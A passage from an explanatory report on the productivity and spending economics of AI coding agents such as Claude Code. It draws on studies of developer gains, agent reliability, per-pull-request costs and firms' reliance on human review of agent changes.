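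Gains that grow over time may also come from better models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The developers' gains fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise while their tool's model stayed the same. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice, but a better model may be more capable as well as more reliable. He et al. couldn't separate the effects of practice and better models at their company. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

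AI raised output by about 44% in the company's newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Agents may make more mistakes in old code, or the older technology may be harder to connect to AI tools. The gap fits both explanations equally well.

More reliable AI wouldn't remove limits that come from customers or the law. If people have no time for more apps, a perfect programming agent won't increase the total time they spend using them. A hospital may need a doctor's signature on a diagnosis no matter how accurate the software is. The app-store figures are consistent with limited demand, but none of these studies measures the effect of regulation.

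### Spending grew anyway

Customers started buying agents before the agents were reliable. At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. Across GitHub, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of public commits by early 2026, about a year after its release. Yet in March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 13% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

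Both can be true because of the cost condition for reviewed work. In April 2026, the company was spending roughly $19 on Claude Code per pull request, which is less than 12 minutes of work for a developer who costs $100 an hour. An agent can fail often and still be worth $19 if it saves more than that on average, after counting the time people spend reviewing and correcting its work.

But rising spending doesn't prove that the tools are worth their cost. Spending per pull request at this company rose more than tenfold in nine months, and a firm that has told its engineers to double their output may buy AI tools before it knows their value. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had already limited their use of AI, although most planned to invest more.

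Firms that buy agents don't necessarily trust them to work alone. In VentureBeat's August survey, only 32% of respondents whose firms used autonomous agents said that any changes to live systems already went ahead without human review, and then only for specific low-risk agents or changes.
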